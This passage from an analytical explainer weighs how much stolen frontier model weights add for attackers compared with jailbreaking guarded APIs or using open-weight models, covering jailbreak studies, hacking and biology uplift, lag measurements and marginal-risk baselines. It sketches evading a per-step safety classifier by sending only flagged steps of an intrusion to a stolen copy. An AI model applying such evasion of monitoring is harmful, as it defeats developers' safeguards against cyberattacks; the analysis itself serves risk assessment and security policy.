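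The model can raise q somewhat by helping people diagnose failures, but they still have to run each test. Anthropic's September report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired one, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members asked Claude why. With stolen weights they could have asked as often as they liked, but each real test would still have needed another rocket. Anthropic banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

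Hacking has fewer physical steps. Someone who has stolen the weights can find a flaw and write an exploit for it on one computer, so q is close to 1 for those steps. But q falls when the attacker also has to get into a particular network, avoid its defenders and, in a theft or extortion, turn the stolen data into money. An attacker with thousands of possible targets can look for one where these steps are easy.

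Defenders can also reduce what a thief gains from searching software for flaws by searching it first, as Anthropic's vetted partners already do with Mythos 5. If defenders have already searched a program with the same model, a stolen copy will find mostly flaws that they missed or haven't yet patched. Anthropic notes that security researchers have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly discloses a flaw. A thief who searches in secret discloses nothing, so defenders benefit only if they find the same flaw themselves. The software most exposed to stolen weights is therefore software that nobody with an equally strong model has checked, and software on old devices that no longer receive updates.

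## Is it true that weights add little for a determined attacker?

Some people who follow AI misuse doubt that stolen weights would help an attacker much. In online debates, they ask why a criminal would steal a model when an innocent-sounding pretext gets a chatbot to write the same ransomware. The argument combines five claims: persistent attackers can jailbreak any deployed model; a jailbreak releases most of what the model can do; steps that no model can perform limit the harm; open-weight models without effective safeguards catch up within months; and anyone skilled enough to steal weights could also jailbreak the model or do without it.

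Some of the claims would be enough on their own, so they don't all have to be true. For example, if a free open-weight model were as good as the stolen one, the theft would be pointless however strong the API's safeguards were. But any claim the argument relies on has to hold for the strongest models, since those are the ones worth stealing.

### Can a persistent attacker jailbreak any model?

The evidence for this claim is good. The strongest is that by the end of 2025 AISI had jailbroken every system it had tried. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had already warned in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) against assuming that a closed model is safer than an open one without checking how well its API safeguards work.

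But a jailbreak can cost too much or stop working too soon. FAR.AI's automated search found jailbreaks cheaply for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, points out that a jailbreak bypasses the safeguards without removing them, so the classifier is still running when the attacker sends the next request.

### Does a jailbreak release most of the ability?

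Sceptics are right that weights add little for plain questions if the attacker has a good jailbreak. The best jailbreak in Zhu and colleagues' tests reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, so an attacker with such a jailbreak would get nearly the same answers from the API as from the weights.

That result applies to a jailbreak that works across a whole subject. A narrow one gives an attacker much less, and jailbreaks seem to reduce a model's ability far more when it acts as an agent than when it answers questions.

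Even if sceptics are right on both points, the weights can still add a lot. The next table starts with the earlier values for an expert team facing a model guarded like Fable 5 and changes them one at a time in the sceptics' favour. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Assumption | A few biology or chemistry questions | Intrusion lasting hours | Search for flaws across thousands of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
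| Values as estimated earlier | 0.40 U | 0.92 U | 1.02 U |
| The team always finds a jailbreak (r = 1) | 0.15 U | 0.87 U | 0.90 U |
| The jailbreak releases everything (k = 1) | 0.05 U | 0.75 U | 0.80 U |
| Nothing interrupts the task (c = 1) | 0 | 0.05 U | 0.30 U |

The two claims are enough to remove nearly all of the added uplift when an attacker needs only a few questions answered, but they remove less than a quarter of it for hacking. The sceptics' conclusion holds for hacking only if a jailbroken agent can also work for hours or weeks without a classifier or an account ban stopping it, and none of the five claims covers that. This was roughly true of Claude in 2025, when GTG-1002 ran its campaign, and is probably still true of weakly guarded services. The evidence on Fable 5 suggests it is not true of that model, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

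### Do steps outside the model limit the harm?

Stolen weights probably do add little for a determined attacker in biology, and the laboratory trial described earlier supports this. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which a language model didn't significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main barrier, so interventions at later steps toward an attack might be stronger. Some people who accept this argue for controls on DNA synthesis, materials and equipment, which would work whether the attacker used a closed, open or stolen model.

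But the physical steps limit jailbreakers and weight thieves alike, so they are a reason to worry less about AI misuse in general. They don't show that jailbreaking a model is as useful as stealing its weights.

Hacking has few such steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get the victim to click once and then make use of the access, but nobody needed a laboratory, and the model did the part that used to take a specialist.

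GLM 5.3 is also open-weight, so anyone can do this without stealing weights. Stolen weights may already add little for exploits based on published fixes, which direct the model to the flaw.

### Do open-weight models catch up too fast for theft to matter?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. By the same reasoning, a stolen model adds nothing once a free one matches it. The claim that stolen weights add little is therefore stronger the sooner a free model matches the stolen one.

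Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged closed ones in general ability from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one rather than come within the margin of error. The earlier comparison of Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5 gave eight months partly because it counted from GPT-5's release, and a model can stay at or near the top for months after its release.

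In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work a non-specialist could do to problems that usually require ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on its simulated network, The Last Ones. CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the same leading open model, GLM-5.2, with its own evaluations.

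| Test | Open-weight model | Matched the closed frontier of | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Varies | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 4 months |
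| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | November 2025 (Opus 4.5) | Under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for models released from January to September 2025, so by its tests open models have gained ground. Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in its October 2025 estimate to four in 2026. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for hacking is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests.

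The true lag could also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. But the LessWrong post warns that outside companies may host open models badly, which would make the gap look bigger than it is. Interconnects notes that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models with very simple tools rather than the agent software that developers train them to use.

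Open models have almost none of the obstacles that API users face. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits, and The Decoder writes that Kimi K3 assisted with offensive operations without pushback. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an open model can do an attacker's task, the attacker has no reason to jailbreak a closed model or steal its weights.

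### What a few months are worth

A lag in months becomes a gap in ability only when combined with the speed of progress:

gap in ability = improvement per month × lag in months

If models improve twice as fast and the lag halves, open models are as far behind in ability as before. Hacking ability rose unusually quickly in 2026. AISI describes the gains from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as some of the largest it has seen, and warns that its lag figures don't predict whether later open models will match them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI was already testing in July, never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, while September's GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. A change that large can easily happen within a lag of four to seven months.

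The measured lag also compares only released models. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. A thief inside a company's systems could take one of these unreleased models and be further ahead of the open models than the table suggests.

The lag also gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Suppose defenders steadily fix the flaws such a model can find, and a thief has a working copy one month after release. The next table gives the share of flaws still unfixed when each attacker gains access, for two hypothetical rates of fixing.

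| Time defenders take to halve the flaws | Thief, after 1 month | Open-weight user, after 4 months | Open-weight user, after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 25% | 9% |
| 12 months | 94% | 79% | 67% |

When defenders fix flaws quickly, someone who steals the weights finds three to eight times as many unfixed flaws as someone who waits for an open model. The sceptics are right that theft adds little when defenders are slow, but only because the defenders didn't use their lead to fix flaws, so an attacker loses little by waiting.

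People disagree about which row is more realistic. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, calls this overstated, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both could be right, because browsers update themselves within days, while some hospital equipment may never get a fix.

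### Could anyone who steals weights do without them?

A team that can break into a frontier AI company can probably afford expert jailbreakers, and a state weapons programme may already employ people who know more than the model. The thief may even prefer the developer's service. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a jailbroken API can help an attacker who already holds an unrestricted copy of the same weights, because the developer has faster machines and better tools around the model. In its example, the attacker's single processor generates about 1 token a second, compared with 100 on the developer's hardware.

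However, a thief can use both the stolen weights and the API. In the 500-step intrusion described earlier, only 20 of the agent's steps looked suspicious to a classifier. The thief could send the other 480 to the fast API and run those 20 on the stolen copy. The copy would handle only 4% of the steps, so slow hardware would be less of a problem, and the developer would see only the harmless-looking steps. In the formula, the weights let c rise towards 1 for the API's share of the work.

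People who can steal the weights may still lack other skills needed for misuse. An intelligence agency's hackers may know nothing about virology, and an employee who copies the weights may not be good at jailbreaking or weapons work. The unrestricted model supplies the expertise they lack.

The most important reply is that the thief can pass the weights on. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can share weights whatever the developer wants. The accounting model covers one attacker, so its results have to be added up across everyone who ends up with a copy. Suppose the weights raise the chance of a successful attack by only 2 percentage points for a state agency with its own experts. The agency then loses control of the weights, and 20 criminal groups get copies that raise their chances by 15 points each. If everyone attacks once, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.02 from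 the agency and 3 from the groups.

Attackers can share jailbreaks too, but a widely shared jailbreak soon stops working, while a copy of the weights doesn't.

This reply has limits. A state that has stolen a valuable model has good reasons to keep it secret, since a leak would expose the theft and give rivals the same advantage. Recipients would also need machines to run the model, which cost about $49,000 a month to rent for one with a trillion parameters. Leaked weights would therefore mainly help groups that have money but lack the skill to jailbreak a well-defended model.

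### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the stolen model with different baselines. Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds beyond the chosen baseline. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for measuring it in open-weight models. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, estimates the risk that exists without the model, identifies existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, so those six couldn't on their own show that open models had added risk.

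Their own 2024 analysis found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools and there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell a malicious search for flaws from a legitimate one. That doubt was fair for API safeguards in 2024, but Fable 5's classifiers have since made malicious searches harder, partly by blocking many legitimate ones too.

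The verdict also depended on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. That assumption would fail if someone stole the strongest model, because the thief would have the same tool as the defenders.

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose an attacker who would otherwise use the best open model succeeds half the time with a stolen model and gets 0.6 U from jailbreaking the same model's API.

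| Baseline | Chance of success without the weights | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 45 points |
| Best open-weight model | 30% | 20 points |
| Jailbroken API of the same model | 42% | 8 points |
| A later open-weight model that has caught up | 50% | 0 |

The 45-point and 8-point figures can rest on the same facts and differ only in their baseline. The jailbroken API is the right baseline for deciding how much extra protection the weights need, but not for judging how dangerous the model is. Measured against it, the added risk in the last row is zero, even though attacks succeed ten times as often as with the internet alone.

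Several papers raise concerns about that last row. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the world before modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each new model looks acceptable compared with the last while total risk keeps growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against earlier ones a "slippery slope", because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights.

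GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some safety frameworks let a company lower its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify deployment by comparison with competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours assessing marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but warns that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

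A forum post called *Marginal risk is BS* goes further and objects to the whole practice of arguing from marginal risk. Its author reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disputed this with an example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2% with all three and 96% with two, so the third developer adds 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total, although it is as dangerous as the others. The commenter's arithmetic is correct, but the example also supports the author's worry, because all three developers could truthfully call their own contribution small.

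Companies could use the sceptical argument about weights in the same way. If each guarded its weights less carefully because a rival's model was nearly as good and easier to get, attackers could soon steal any company's weights.

### How the argument depends on time

The argument that weights add little was strong when safeguards could be broken in minutes, as one leading system's were in AISI's biology tests. For a model like that, r is 1 for any serious attacker. If k and c are both 0.95 for a few questions, the weights add about 0.10 U, too little for most attackers to risk stealing them.

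The argument that stolen weights add little for a determined attacker has weakened for the best-defended models, because developers have made jailbreaks hard and added checks on every step of a long task. But those safeguards cover only some models and subjects, and the argument is nearly as strong as before for the rest.

Comparisons also go out of date after a theft. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, since people can keep fine-tuning it. The same is true of stolen weights, because an old copy becomes more useful to its holder if someone discovers a better way to fine-tune or steer models. A developer who learned of the discovery could adjust its API's safeguards but not the stolen copy.

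Two kinds of change could make the sceptics right again about the strongest models. The first would bring r × k × c back up to e. Developers might loosen their classifiers because customers complain about blocked work, or AI agents might become so good at finding jailbreaks that they are easy to get even on well-defended services. The growth of verified-access programmes could have the same effect for attackers who hijack an account. For long hacking tasks, though, the monitoring would also have to fail.

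The second would bring U close to zero. If a company published the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones, stealing weights would lose its value for every task, however well the APIs were defended. A weakly guarded commercial model of the same strength would have the same effect, at least for attackers who can jailbreak it. AISI's and Epoch AI's figures for 2026 both put open models at least four months behind closed ones in hacking.
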